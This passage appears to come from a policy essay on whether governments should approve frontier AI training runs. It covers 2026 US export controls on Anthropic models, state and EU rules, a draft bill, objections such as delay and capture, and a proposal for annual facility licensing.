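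Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the action against Fable a chaotic ban on its use by foreigners. In practice, the public lost access to both models until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that officials had cleared it for general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that companies now treat a voluntary programme as compulsory because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

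That reading is persuasive, and commentators with quite different politics share it. FAI, a think tank, predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order, and its *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a licensing regime in practice. But officials still had not published the framework in October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Federal officials have shown that they can take a finished model away from the public, but not that they can judge a training plan. The June action did not stop Anthropic from training its next model.

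California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, by the day they deploy a new model, a report on it. They do not need permission for either step. Anthropic's disclosure is also relevant because a model that uses less computing can fall outside the definition even if it is its developer's best. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed changes that brought it close to California's law.

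Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a training run before it begins. The company must also assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model from theft. But it does not need the Commission's permission to train the model, and the Commission's strongest powers, such as ordering a company to withdraw a model, apply to models on the market.

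| Place | Before training | At or near release |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No approval needed | Voluntary access for the government up to 30 days before; export controls can remove a model |
| California | A published risk plan, but no approval of the run | A published report on each new model the law covers |
| New York | Much as in California, once the law takes effect | Much as in California |
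| European Union | Notification once the company knows it will pass the threshold | Duties to assess and reduce risks; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

Congress is considering stronger rules. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block the release or use of a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the bill much weaker than a rival, the FRONTIER Act, and thinks it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The imminent-risk test would be almost useless before training, because a model that doesn't exist yet can hardly pose an imminent risk.

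### The case against a gate on training

Delay is the most obvious drawback. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that even the limits on releases in June could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. If training paused for a month, a company renting 30,000 chips at $2 an hour each would pay about $43 million for idle hardware.

Belfield replies that companies already plan and assess these runs carefully, so sharing the assessment with a government would add little work. Belfield adds that only a few companies could train frontier models, and that each would do so once or twice a year. That estimate of frequency is outdated, since Anthropic alone released several models in 2026. Staged approval would still reduce delays, because the company could start pretraining while the body studied the plans for reinforcement learning. The body would also need firm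 deadlines. If it missed one, the company should be able to ask a court for a quick decision rather than receive automatic approval, which would reward a government for understaffing the body.

Capture is harder to deal with. Reviewers may come from the companies they regulate and hope to return to them. Large developers might welcome a demanding process that smaller competitors could not afford. Paying reviewers well would help, as would banning them from working for a developer for a few years after they leave, although the ban would make recruitment harder.

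Politicians can also capture an approval process. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party access to the newest model before an election and denies it to the other. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action against Anthropic may have had more to do with the administration's feud with the company than with danger from the model. This is speculation, but outsiders can't rule it out because there are no published rules. An approval requirement for training would be easier to abuse than one for releases, because the public may never hear about a model that officials stopped a company from making.

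Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* objects to the broad discretion behind the June order. This is a good argument against giving a president an unwritten veto, but a weaker one against an approval requirement that Congress creates, with published criteria, written reasons and a right to go to court. The Center for American Progress wants similar limits on any power to restrict a model, and would make the restriction temporary. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order already contains the parts of a workable system but fails to make them mandatory. But making them mandatory before publishing the rules would make abuse easier.

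A company might also move its training to another country. Belfield proposes denying advanced chips to countries without a suitable system of regulation, with an international agency to inspect them. This depends on large training runs being easy to find. To complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a company would need roughly 29,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Inspectors should be able to find a data centre of that size if its host country cooperates. But backslashN worries that if frontier models need less computing than people thought, developers with smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to build dangerous ones. Export controls also wouldn't affect chips already abroad.

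The most serious objection to approving training runs is that nobody can foresee what a model will be able to do. A review body would have to guess, so it may block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and its approval may make everyone less careful later. Staged review answers much of this objection, because the body would approve precautions at the start and judge the model's abilities as they appeared. But a critic could fairly ask why the government should approve individual runs instead of requiring good security from every company with enough computing power to train a frontier model.

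For most training runs, it may be better for a regulator to license a developer's facilities and monitoring for a year at a time than to approve each one, much as laboratories must meet a containment level before they handle dangerous microbes. The developer would notify the regulator of each run and send in test results at agreed stages. It would need approval before starting a run only if its current model had already reached a dangerous level, or if the new model needed better security than its licence covered.
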